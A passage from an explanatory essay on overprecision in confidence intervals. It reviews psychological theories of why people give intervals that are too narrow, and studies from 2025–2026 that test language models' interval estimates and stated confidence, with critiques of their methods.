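The simple rule also predicts the same hit rate on every question, because the width grows in proportion to the expected error. But *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) reports higher hit rates on questions where the average interval was narrower. People who gave narrower intervals, however, had lower hit rates, which makes sense if they cared more about being informative.

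### Intervals as guesses

Dorst and Mandelkern's version of the trade-off can explain this pattern. They treat an interval as a guess, which is worth nothing if it is false. If it is true, it is worth more the more alternatives it rules out:

Expected value = probability that the guess is true × J^(share of possible answers ruled out)

J measures how much the person cares about informativeness. Suppose Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election, Don 35% and Ron 20%. "Joe will win" rules out two of the three possible answers, and "Joe or Don will win" rules out one. If J is above about 6, "Joe will win" is the better guess, even though it is probably false.

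The same formula applies to the population of the United Kingdom, if the possible answers are ten bands of 10 million people each. The next table sets J at 10 and compares a woman who knows something about the subject with a man who knows less.

| Guess (millions) | Answers ruled out | Her probability | Value to her | His probability | Value to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 | 9 of 10 | 40% | 3.2 | 20% | 1.6 |
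| 50–80 | 7 of 10 | 80% | 4.0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 40–90 | 5 of 10 | 96% | 3.0 | 74% | 2.3 |
| 30–100 | 3 of 10 | 100% | 2.0 | 90% | 1.8 |

The best range for both to give is 50 to 80 million, although she is 80% sure it contains the answer and he is only 50% sure. Even if their beliefs are perfectly calibrated, a researcher who treats these ranges as 90% intervals will conclude that she is overprecise by 10 percentage points and he by 40. This version therefore predicts more overprecision on subjects people know less about, as Block and Harper found with unfamiliar quantities.

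If people narrow their intervals to be informative, they should also do better when researchers ask for each bound separately. Someone asked for a number that is 95% likely to be too low can answer "50 million" as completely as "60 million", so they have no reason to prefer the higher figure. In Soll and Klayman's experiment, asking separately raised the share of 80% intervals that contained the true answer from 39% to 57%. The wish to be informative doesn't explain the remaining 23 points of overprecision.

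Dorst and Mandelkern conclude that narrow intervals are not necessarily irrational. For example, a dinner guest who says they will come between 5 and 8 will probably be right, but the cook would rather have a more precise time, even if it might be slightly wrong.

One objection is that people should widen their intervals when a researcher explicitly asks for 90%, even if they have good reason to give 50% intervals as helpful guesses in daily life. Dorst and Mandelkern accept that participants misunderstand the question, but reply that people treat it as a request for a guess because almost every question they face under uncertainty is one. They compare this mistake to one in the Stroop task, in which people asked to name the colour of the word "red" printed in black sometimes say "red". That mistake comes from a habit of reading that is useful nearly everywhere else.

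Dorst and Mandelkern also reply that participants usually have nothing to gain from giving true 90% intervals. Paying for hits would encourage enormous intervals, and paying for a 90% hit rate would encourage nine enormous intervals and one absurdly narrow one. Researchers can avoid both problems by charging people the width of their interval plus 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. Raising the upper bound by one unit then costs one unit but saves up to 20 if the truth is higher. This is worthwhile as long as the person thinks there is more than a 5% chance that it is. The same holds for lowering the lower bound, so a 90% interval has the lowest expected cost. Dorst and Mandelkern's theory predicts that suitable payments would make people widen their intervals. If people didn't, Dorst and Mandelkern would count that as a failure of rationality, at least in that task.

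Experiments show that informativeness cannot fully explain overprecision. Mannes and Moore found overprecision in people who gave no intervals and only had to shift their estimates to win lottery tickets. Moore and Healy paid students for accurate probabilities under a rule that rewarded honesty, and the students were still overprecise by 17 points.

### Remembering only a few cases

Juslin, Winman and Hansson think that people report what they remember without distorting it, but don't allow for how little they remember. They call this the naive sampling model and apply it to intervals in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). Hansson and colleagues had already set out the steps in 2003, with the population of Burma as their example:

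1. A person recalls a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia.
2. She recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries, say four.
3. She assumes that these four are representative and reads her interval off them. For a 100% interval, she gives the smallest and the largest of the four populations. For a 50% interval, she gives the values that cut off the bottom and top quarters.

Even if she recalls the four countries at random, her 100% intervals will contain the truth only 60% of the time. Imagine ranking Burma and the four remembered countries by population. Burma is equally likely to be in any of the five places. It falls outside the range of the other four if it comes first or last, which happens two times in five. For any number n of randomly remembered cases:

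Hit rate of the full range = (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

This gives 50% for three cases and 67% for five. She would need 19 cases to reach 90%. Hansson and colleagues also got 50% for three cases when they simulated the process with the real populations of 188 countries.

Intervals based on a small sample miss the true value too often for two reasons. A small sample usually varies less than the population it comes from, and its centre usually differs from the population's. According to Hansson and colleagues, the first problem reduces the hit rate of a 50% interval based on four cases to 39%, and the second reduces it further to 34%.

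Judging an interval avoids both problems because the share of a small sample that falls inside a given interval is correct on average, whereas the range of a small sample is too narrow on average. Suppose a man sees an interval that contains the populations of 60% of Asian countries and has to say how likely it is to contain Burma's. He recalls the populations of four Asian countries and reports the share that fall inside. His answer may be 25% one time and 75% another, but over many such judgments his answers average 60%, which is correct.

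The model therefore predicts almost no overprecision when people evaluate intervals, but Hansson and colleagues' students were still overprecise by about 10 points. The researchers suggest that the students who judged the intervals remembered some of the same countries as the students who produced the intervals. If a student judging an interval thinks of the same four countries as the student who produced it, all four fall inside the interval, and the judging student is as sure as the first. This is plausible, since some countries come to mind more easily than others, but the experiment didn't test it.

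In *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2004), 26 people learned the incomes of 136 imaginary companies. Half went through the list twice and half four times, with feedback. The people with more training gave more accurate estimates, but their intervals were no better calibrated. Assuming that people relied on a sample of five cases gave the best fit to both groups' results. One interpretation the researchers offer is that people can hold only a few cases in mind at once, however many they have learned. This could explain why experts often have hit rates close to those of novices.

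With 13 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The model also failed to predict that the two groups' intervals would differ in width. A year earlier, the same researchers had said the model fitted the observation that experts are often better calibrated, if experts have larger samples to draw on. If the assumed sample size can be changed to suit each finding, the model can fit either result.

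Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) provide more direct evidence that people rely on small samples of what they know. In four experiments, people sometimes guessed values that they knew, when asked, to be the least likely. Someone who thinks of only a few cases will occasionally think of an unusual one and base a guess on it, which would not happen if they consulted everything they knew.

Limited memory can't explain everything, because Brown's participants still missed far too often with years of figures in front of them. The model also can't explain why separate bounds work better unless we assume that people combine what they recall for each bound. Suppose each question makes the person think of four new countries. Burma will still be below the smallest of the first four one time in five, and above the largest of the second four one time in five, so the hit rate stays at about 60%. It rises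 to 78% only if she uses all eight countries for both bounds.

### Starting from a best guess

If intervals are too narrow because people anchor on a best guess, writing the guess down first should not help. Block and Harper found that it helped, while Mandel and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the guess came first. Yaniv and Foster's plus-or-minus group also wrote down a guess first and did about as well as the group that gave only 95% intervals, but the two groups had different instructions.

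Supporters of anchoring can reply that everybody makes a private guess even when not asked for one. But then researchers can't remove the anchor to test its effect, and the reply still doesn't explain the improvement Block and Harper found.

### Overlooking ways to be wrong

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposes that people are too sure because they neglect the ways they could be wrong. When there are many ways to be wrong, it is hard to think of them all.

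Suppose a builder will finish a house by June unless one of ten independent problems occurs, each with a 5% chance. The chance of finishing on time is 60%. If she thinks of only three of the problems, and judges each of them correctly, she will be 86% sure of finishing on time. Her excess confidence comes entirely from the seven problems she left out, so she can be overconfident without wishing to impress anyone.

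Moore argues that this explains why the form of the question matters so much. For example, a separate question about the upper bound prompts people to consider how the truth might be higher than they think. The wider intervals that Haran obtained with SPIES, which covers every possible value, also seem to fit the theory, but they are doubtful evidence for it because Hu and Simmons found that SPIES didn't make people less confident.

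The "known unknowns" experiments are better evidence. Walters, Fernbach, Fox and Sloman (2017) asked people to write down their thoughts as they answered two-option trivia questions and stated their confidence. Those who thought more about what they didn't know were less overconfident. In two further studies, before people stated their confidence, the researchers asked them to list relevant things they didn't know. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and more than asking them to consider why the other answer might be right did. It lowered confidence on subjects where people had been overconfident but not where they had been well calibrated or underconfident, so the exercise didn't just make everyone more cautious. However, these studies measured item confidence, which mixes overprecision with overestimation, and they don't show that listing unknowns would widen people's intervals enough.

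Moore extends the theory to artificial agents, which he also describes as overprecise. A weather-forecasting program can calculate how much small errors in the starting data affect its forecast, but that calculation leaves out errors in the program's equations. On this view, any system that can't consider every way of being wrong is at risk of overprecision, even without vanity or a wish to be helpful. Moore's article appeared online in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT, and in print in 2023.

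The theory predicts only the direction of the error, not its size, because it is hard to count the ways a person could be wrong about, say, the length of the Nile, or to tell how many of them she considered.

### Whether miscalibration is irrational

All these explanations leave open whether people who are overprecise are being unreasonable. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that researchers have been too quick to assume so. His main example is a test in which people choose the larger of two American cities. About 200 people were 75% confident on average, but only 45% of their answers were right. Dorst distinguishes three quantities:

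- C is people's average confidence.
- T is the share of their answers that are true.
- R is the average confidence that would be rational, given their evidence.

Researchers find that people's confidence is higher than the share of their answers that are right, and conclude that people are more confident than they should be. This follows only if the share of right answers is a good guide to how confident people should be, which nobody has measured. Dorst found no study that treated it as a separate quantity.

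He describes cases in which T is a bad guide. A girl whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook will get many answers wrong, but she is misinformed rather than irrational. In another case, an urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails, and somebody draws one coin and tosses it ten times. Before the draw, it is rational to be 60% confident that each toss will land heads. But either all ten will or none will, so a rational person is certain to be miscalibrated.

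The urn is like the finance chiefs' forecasts in early 2008, when one crash made all 280 intervals miss, and the textbook is like a deceptive quiz question. In another of Dorst's cases, a coin with a 60% chance of heads lands heads only 30 times in 100 tosses, and a person who expected 60 heads has just been unlucky. That result is six standard deviations below the expected number, so luck this bad is far too rare to explain decades of experiments.

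Dorst thinks researchers can still use calibration to study rationality, but they should first work out how far a rational person would depart from perfect calibration on a given test, and then compare people with that standard. He also accepts that calibration is a good guide to how wrong people's past judgments were and how they could do better. Most of the article concerns two-option questions, though he suggests that the argument also applies to intervals.

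For intervals, the argument is strongest when people answer a few related questions without feedback. It is weaker when the same error appears across many subjects, because misleading evidence and bad luck should sometimes make people underprecise, and studies of interval production rarely find that. It is weaker still for people who have seen their own results. A finance chief whose last several intervals missed the true value has good evidence that the next one should be wider.

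People have been found to give the same interval at 75% and 99% confidence. Hardly any evidence could justify this, whatever R is. Dorst and Mandelkern defend it by arguing that people don't mean both confidence levels.

### Which findings each explanation fits

| Finding | Informativeness | Naive sampling | Anchoring | Neglect of ways to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less overprecision when people evaluate intervals | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
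| Similar widths at different confidence levels | Yes | No | Possibly | No |
| Wider intervals where errors are larger | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Higher hit rates with separate bounds | Yes | Only if people combine the cases | No | Yes |
| Higher hit rates after writing down a guess | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Overprecision inferred from payoffs | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Little allowance for one's own ignorance | No | Yes | No | Yes |

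"Possibly" is common in the last column because Moore's theory doesn't specify which questions make people think of which errors. Naive sampling makes the most exact predictions, so its failures are clearer. In Hansson and colleagues' experiment, where each person answered at all three confidence levels, people widened their intervals when asked for more confidence, as the model predicts. But the model can't explain why people who answer at only one level give intervals of about the same width whichever level they are given.

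The informativeness and naive sampling explanations are compatible. A person could form too narrow a belief from a few remembered cases, then give an even narrower interval to be informative. Only the first error would remain when she bets or judges somebody else's interval. Together, the two explanations fit the main results better than either does alone, but the combination is harder to refute.

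Intervals that are too wide are a problem for every explanation except informativeness. When Moore and Schatz asked participants for 50% intervals for the number on a bingo ball, the intervals contained the number 66% of the time, although participants had no need to remember cases and little to overlook. In Dorst and Mandelkern's formula, somebody with a J of about 4.6 would choose an interval covering 66% of the balls whether the researcher asked for 50% or 90%. Because J was chosen here to fit the result, the formula did not predict it, but it does show how one habit could make people's 50% intervals too wide and their 90% intervals too narrow.

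## Language models given interval-estimation tasks

Somebody who gives the same interval whatever confidence level a researcher requests will be overprecise at high levels and underprecise at low ones. In 2025, researchers found almost exactly this pattern in a language model. Researchers can give language models the same tasks as people thousands of times, and because each request starts afresh, earlier answers don't influence later ones.

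### Fixing the confidence level in the request

Most earlier studies of overconfidence in language models asked a model to state how confident it was in its answer. In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) objected that developers train models to follow instructions, not to examine their own knowledge, so a stated confidence may be as unreliable as anything else a model makes up. They therefore fixed the confidence level in the prompt and asked for an interval, as psychologists do with people. This only partly avoids the problem, because a model can't choose a suitable width without some information about how wrong it is likely to be.

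The model had to give a lower bound that the right answer had only a small chance of falling below, and an upper bound that it had only a small chance of exceeding. The prompt also described the two bounds as a single range that the model should be, for example, 90% sure contained the answer, and noted that the bounds should be further apart when the model is less certain. A second version of the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step.

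Bahaj and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models long since replaced by newer ones. They asked every question five times at each of five confidence levels. The questions came from three sets: 3,262 about companies' financial reports, 2,058 from medical exams, and 1,606 from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. All the answers were numbers, such as the recommended number of doses of an oral typhoid vaccine (3).

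The next table gives the hit rates at each confidence level.

| Model and questions | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, financial | 7% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, financial | 17% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, medical | 49% | 47% | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 60% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MMLU | 60% | 59% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
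| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 69% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU, with step-by-step reasoning | 81% | 81% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

The hit rates hardly change with the requested confidence level. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's intervals were too narrow at the 95% level (overprecise by 28 percentage points) and too wide at the 60% level (underprecise by 9 points). On the medical questions, it was well calibrated at 60% and overprecise by 35 points at 95%. A researcher who tested only one level might or might not have found overprecision, depending on the level.

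A hit rate above the confidence level doesn't always mean that the intervals were too wide. If a model can state the number of vaccine doses exactly, even an interval from 3 to 3 is a hit. A model that could answer two-thirds of the questions exactly would have a hit rate of at least 67% at every confidence level. The result at 60% is therefore weaker evidence of underprecision than people's wide intervals for the number on the bingo ball, which nobody could have known.

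The hit rates on the financial questions may be very low because the models had to guess figures they had never received. The parts of the prompt that Bahaj and colleagues list include the question but no extract from the company's report. Missing information would explain poor estimates, but the models should then have given very wide intervals instead of narrow ones.

### Whether the widths follow the requested level

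Bahaj and colleagues conclude that the width of a model's intervals does not depend on the confidence level in the prompt. Part of their evidence is the correlation between the two, which was between −0.01 and +0.01 for each model and set of questions. The correlation is poor evidence because they calculated it from the raw widths, and the answers differ greatly in size. The largest of the 1,606 MMLU answers is 9.8 trillion, about half the sum of them all.

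Suppose a model followed the instruction perfectly, widening every interval by the amount a normal distribution requires, and its widths were proportional to the answers. One or two huge answers would then account for nearly all the variation in width, so the correlation between width and confidence level would be at most about 0.014. The correlations that Bahaj and colleagues report for MMLU run from −0.007 to +0.003, and they typically varied by about 0.01 when the researchers recalculated them from different samples of the answers. This measure can therefore barely distinguish a model that adjusts its intervals perfectly from one that doesn't adjust them at all.

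The flat hit rates are better evidence, although a model that got two-thirds of the answers exactly right and was hopelessly wrong about the rest would also have a flat hit rate, even if it widened its intervals. Another of the study's results makes this explanation unlikely. When Bahaj and colleagues ran the same question three times and took the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, GPT-4o-mini's hit rate rose from 68% to 76% on MMLU and from 60% to 71% on the medical questions. Combining nine intervals from different confidence levels raised the rates to 85% and 82%. Many of the missed answers were therefore close enough for a wider interval to include them. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval should be 2.3 times as wide as a 60% interval, and that much extra width would almost certainly have raised the hit rate.

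An appendix to the study avoids the problem of scale by dividing each interval's width by the size of its larger bound. It doesn't give separate figures for each confidence level, so it doesn't directly test whether intervals widen as the level rises. But the averages it plots seem to come from all five levels, and for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU they lie between roughly 0.27 and 0.38. If the average was 0.28 at the 60% level, proper widening would have raised it to about 0.55 at the 95% level. The model may have widened its intervals a little, but probably much less than it should have.

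Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found the same insensitivity at higher confidence levels. Their test, FermiEval, uses Fermi questions, which ask for a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They took 1,000 such questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition, and used half for testing. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model for intervals at the 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% levels.

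On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. The models had to give their bounds as whole powers of ten. For a well-calibrated judge, this rounding would tend to make intervals slightly too wide, so it can't explain the misses.

Bahaj and colleagues suggest that models either don't understand confidence or can't adjust it on instruction. But people often behave the same way. In both studies of models, each separate request mentioned only one confidence level, so the closest comparison is with experiments in which each group of people answered at only one level. People who gave intervals at several levels did widen them at higher levels, by roughly half as much as they should have. Asking a model for a 60% and a 95% interval in the same conversation would show whether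 models do this too, but neither study did so.

### Wider intervals on harder sets of questions

Relative to the size of the numbers, both models gave their widest intervals on the financial questions, narrower ones on the medical questions and the narrowest on MMLU. Their hit rates were lowest on the financial questions, higher on the medical questions and highest on MMLU. Bahaj and colleagues conclude that the models have some information about how hard a task is, even though they can't adjust their confidence when told to.

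Block and Harper found that people also widen their intervals for unfamiliar quantities. Like people, the models did not widen theirs enough. By the appendix's measure, GPT-4o-mini's intervals were about twice as wide on the financial questions as on MMLU, but they still missed the true value about four times out of five.

But there is much less evidence for models than for people. It comes from comparing three sets of questions, and it doesn't show whether a model gives wider intervals within a set where its errors are larger, as people usually do. The appendix's measure also depends on how close the answers are to zero. The intervals from 95 to 105 and from −5 to 5 are both ten units wide, but their relative widths are about 0.1 and 2. A set with many answers near zero can therefore seem to produce more uncertainty than it does.

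### Scoring an interval

A hit rate doesn't show how wide the intervals are or how badly they miss. Epstein and colleagues therefore also used the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972:

Interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the interval misses the truth

α is the probability the interval leaves out, so it is 0.1 for a 90% interval and 0.01 for a 99% interval. The distance is zero if the interval contains the truth, and lower scores are better. At the 90% level each unit of distance costs 20 points, the same charge that would give people a reason to state true 90% intervals. At the 99% level it costs 200.

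FermiEval measures both width and distance in powers of ten. Suppose a model's interval for the pennies runs from 10 to 12, and the answer is 13. The interval is two powers wide and misses by one, so it scores 2 + 20 = 22 as a 90% interval and 2 + 200 = 202 as a 99% interval. An interval from 6 to 14 scores 8 at either level. A model asked for 99% confidence should therefore be much more willing to give the wider interval.

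GPT-4o-mini's average score was 27.9 at the 90% level and 237.6 at the 99% level. If the model gave the same intervals at both levels, these scores imply that the intervals were 4.6 powers of ten wide on average, and that those that missed the true value did so by an average of more than three powers of ten, a factor of over 1,000. On the same assumption, the score at the 95% level would be 51. The actual score was 56, which is consistent with the model giving much the same intervals at all three levels.

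### Correcting intervals afterwards

If a model's intervals are consistently too narrow, a user can widen them without changing the model. Epstein and colleagues did this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the amount of widening by looking at past misses. It works as follows:

1. The model gives intervals for a number of questions with known answers, the calibration set.
2. For each interval, the user calculates how far the truth lies outside it. If the truth is inside, the figure is minus the distance to the nearer bound.
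3. The user sorts these figures from lowest to highest and picks the one whose position is the confidence level times one more than the number of questions, rounded up.
4. The user moves both bounds of every new interval outwards by that amount.

Suppose there are nine calibration questions, the confidence level is 80%, and the figures are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7. Five of the nine intervals contain the truth. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth figure is 3, so the interval for the pennies widens by 3 at each end, from 10 to 12 to 7 to 15. The wider interval contains the answer.

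After this correction, the hit rates in FermiEval almost matched the confidence levels. The average interval score fell by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level, although the paper's abstract gives a reduction of 54%.

However, the corrected 99% intervals were probably of little use. GPT-4o-mini's average score for them was still 109. If 1% of the intervals missed, a score this high means they were at least 50 powers of ten wide on average, or the few misses were off by about 30 powers of ten, or something in between. A few extreme errors can make every interval enormous, as with Yaniv and Foster's participants.

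The method guarantees the hit rate however badly calibrated the model is, but only if the new questions are like those in the calibration set. A correction based on Science Olympiad questions might fail badly on hospital statistics. The paper's version also widens every interval by the same amount, even for questions the model can answer exactly.

Epstein and colleagues also tried to get better intervals without a calibration set. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next piece. They took the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to different whole numbers as the answer, and built intervals from the most probable ones.

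| Confidence level | Hit rate of stated intervals | Hit rate of intervals built from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Most of the overprecision disappeared at the 90% and 95% levels. This suggests that much of it arises when the model writes down its bounds, not in the probabilities from which it produces an answer. Haran and colleagues reported a similar improvement when people spread probabilities over bins, and there is a similar reason for caution. At the 90% level, the new intervals had a worse interval score than the stated ones (33.3 compared with 27.9), so some must have been much too wide or missed by a long way. The new intervals scored better at the two higher levels.

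### A theory of truncated distributions

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it uses only part of its probability distribution each time it answers. In their theory, each request exposes one continuous slice of the distribution, in a random position, and the model treats this slice as the whole. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, β. An interval that contains a share C of the slice therefore contains only C × β of the full distribution. If the full distribution is well calibrated:

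Hit rate = confidence level × β

With a β of 0.65, the hit rate is 64% at the 99% level and 59% at the 90% level. The theory can therefore explain why hit rates in FermiEval barely changed across confidence levels. It resembles the naive sampling model of Juslin and colleagues, in which people treat a few remembered cases as representative of all cases.

The theory fits less well at lower confidence levels. With the same β, it predicts a hit rate of 39% at the 60% level, and no value of β can raise that prediction above 60%. But GPT-4o-mini had a hit rate of 69% at that level on MMLU. The model may have known the exact answers to many of those questions, so that even a narrow interval contained them. Its hit rate should then still have risen with the confidence level because of the other questions, but it fell slightly. The two studies used different questions, so this doesn't refute the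 theory for Fermi questions. Running FermiEval at the 50% or 60% level would test this directly.

If the theory is right, asking the same question many times should help, since each request exposes a different slice. For a 90% interval, the user would take the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this method recovers the right interval as the number of requests grows, but they don't report trying it.

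The results from Bahaj and colleagues give some idea of how well it might work. Taking the outermost bounds of several runs raised hit rates considerably, so a model's answers do vary between runs. Averaging the bounds of three runs did not help. GPT-4o-mini's hit rate on MMLU was 65% with averaging, compared with 68% for single intervals. Averaging people's intervals has the same weakness. The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini three of its earlier intervals for each question and asked it to propose a better one, but the new intervals contained the answer only 59% of the time.

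### Larger models and more reasoning

The models in these two studies were small or old, so the results may not apply to more capable models. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (April 2026), Hobor, Brcic and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nine were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and the researchers set most of these to low, medium or high effort.

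One study asked language models for an estimate and a 95% interval for each of 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. It used true values calculated from large datasets and chose figures that don't appear word for word in published sources, so that a model couldn't simply repeat them.

The 95% intervals contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the level of effort. If errors follow a normal distribution and narrowness is the only problem, the best intervals were about 3.4 times too narrow and the worst about 17 times. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the truth 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

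When models reasoned at higher effort, their intervals became wider relative to their estimates, but neither hit rates nor accuracy improved significantly across the models as a whole. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some models left many questions unanswered at low effort, and the questions they did answer tended to be easier. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 89% of the questions because it used up its allowance of text before reaching one.

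Some intervals missed the true value because they were in the wrong place. For statistics from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Widening such intervals would raise the hit rate, but the estimates would still be too low.

Hobor and colleagues also applied a conformal correction, but theirs multiplies each interval's width rather than adding a fixed amount. It brought hit rates close to 95% in most cases. They write that the intervals had to become two to five times as wide, but their formula implies four to ten times, because it extends the new interval by two to five times the old interval's full width on each side of the estimate.

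The study used about 30 calibration questions for each combination of model, effort level and subject. With 30 questions, the correction for a 95% level depends entirely on the largest error. The paper recommends at least 15 questions, but by the usual rule no finite interval can guarantee a 95% hit rate with fewer than 19.

Two later studies found overprecision when models had relevant information available. *CausalDS* (July 2026) asked models to analyse data and give a 95% interval for the size of a causal effect. Every model's intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and most models fell far short. The best-calibrated model on the more realistic of its two tests did not have the highest overall score. Brown's participants also missed far too often, even though they had years of past figures. Unlike them, a model analysing data has the advantage of being able to calculate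 an interval with a standard statistical formula.

In *Predictive Credit* (October 2026), models forecast the results of machine-learning experiments. Their 80% intervals contained the result between 46% and 54% of the time, depending on how much information they had about the experiment. Replacing a short description with a full one made the intervals 21% wider on average, but the hit rate went from 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As with extra reasoning effort, the models did not widen the intervals that needed it.

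A search in December 2026 found no interval test of a model released late that year. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested the more recent Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it measured their stated confidence in single answers. The hit rates above therefore come from models that newer ones have overtaken. Larger models did better in the April study, so the newest models may well do better too, but even the best in that study were far from calibrated.

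### Comparisons with people

Some studies directly compare models' intervals with people's. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve models from 2022 to 2024 questions that psychologists had used to study human biases. One prompt asked for 90% intervals for 20 facts, such as the height of Mount Everest and the length of an Asian elephant's pregnancy. The prompt included a warning that intervals could be too wide or too narrow. The researchers ran it 100 times on each model and classed each response as rational, human-like or neither.

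The four leading models gave very different results. Bini and colleagues classed 100% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses as rational, 99% of Claude 3 Opus's, 51% of GPT-4's and none of Llama 3 70B's. They classed the rest of GPT-4's responses and all of Llama 3 70B's as human-like.

These percentages are not hit rates, and they don't show how wide the intervals were. They may also reflect knowledge more than calibration. The questions ask for well-known facts, such as the year in which Bell patented the telephone, and a model that can recall the answers can give narrow intervals that almost always contain them. The models in the April 2026 study were newer but were asked to estimate statistics they could not recall, and all of them were severely overprecise. Running the same 20 questions 100 times shows that a model answers consistently, but it adds little to the evidence because a few lucky or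 unlucky questions would affect every run.

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, avoided well-known facts by inventing companies and generating their earnings at random. In one question, a company's quarterly earnings jump between $1.3 million and $8.2 million, and the model has to give an 80% interval for the next quarter. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt described a rational investor, the 80% intervals contained the result 47% of the time according to one table and 49% according to another. When it described an overconfident investor, they contained the result 30% of the time. Describing a character in the prompt can therefore change a model's overprecision considerably, whereas changing the confidence level in the prompt did not in the other studies.

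Yee and Koh conclude that the models were more overconfident than people. They say people's 80% intervals contain the truth about 65% of the time, a figure they attribute to a meta-analysis by Moore and Healy of more than 200 studies with over 20,000 participants. That description doesn't fit Moore and Healy's 2008 article, which counts how many studies examined each form of overconfidence and reports one experiment with 82 students. The article also summarizes earlier research in which people's 90% intervals contain the truth less than half the time. Their 80% intervals should not contain it more often, so the 65% figure conflicts with this summary.

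Whether a model seems more or less overprecise than people depends on which group of people it is compared with. A model with a hit rate of 47% is less overprecise than the finance chiefs (36%) or the participants in Soll and Klayman's study who gave a single range (39%), but more overprecise than those who gave each bound separately (57%).

Bahaj and colleagues make a similar mistake about the intervals GPT-4o-mini proposed after receiving its own earlier ones. Its hit rate fell, which they say contrasts sharply with research finding that people do better when they can use other participants' answers. They cite Haran and colleagues, who instead compared different ways of asking for an interval. People's hit rates didn't improve when Block and Harper showed them another participant's guess.

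Even an accurate human figure would be a poor benchmark for a model tested on different questions, because hit rates depend on the questions asked. Block and Harper's students did much better on familiar quantities than on unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o-mini's hit rate ranged from about 18% to 68% across three sets of questions. To compare overprecision in models and people, researchers would have to give both the same questions in the same format, and choose questions that neither can answer from memory.

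## Language models asked how sure they are and how they compare with others

Researchers can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right, instead of asking it for an interval. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers and got 79% right. If every question counts equally, the study's detailed tables imply lower averages of about 81% and 72%, but the gap is still nine percentage points.

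The gap varied widely between sets of questions. The next table averages the results of all 11 models on five of the six sets.

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension from a college entrance exam (SAT-EN) | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam (LSAT-AR) | 84% | 59% | +25 |
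| Answers supplied by the researchers, about half of them false (HaluEval) | 69% | 52% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, which resembles the hard-easy effect in people. But the average for the logic puzzles combines two different groups of models. Four models solved at least 95% of the puzzles, and none was overconfident by more than five points. The other seven solved 29% to 45%, and their average confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. These figures cover only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the researchers dropped every question that at least one model failed to answer in a usable form.

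The sets also differ in subject and format, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the pattern.

### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues designed their sixth set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. It works as follows:

1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years. It also sets a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
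2. The model guesses the man's age at death, say 78.
3. The model states the probability that this guess is within the margin, say 35% for a margin of five years.
4. The researchers calculate the true probability from US life tables, which give the chance that a person of each age dies within a year.

For the last step, they add up the chances of dying at each age within the margin:

True probability = sum of (chance of living to that age × chance of then dying at that age)

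Suppose a man is 98, and the chance of dying is 30% at age 98, 33% for men who reach 99 and 36% for men who reach 100. A guess that he will die at 99, with a margin of one year, covers all three ages, so the true probability that it is right is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.33 + 0.70 × 0.67 × 0.36, or about 70%. A model that states 90% is overconfident by 20 points. Because the researchers know the true probability for each answer, luck doesn't affect the score.

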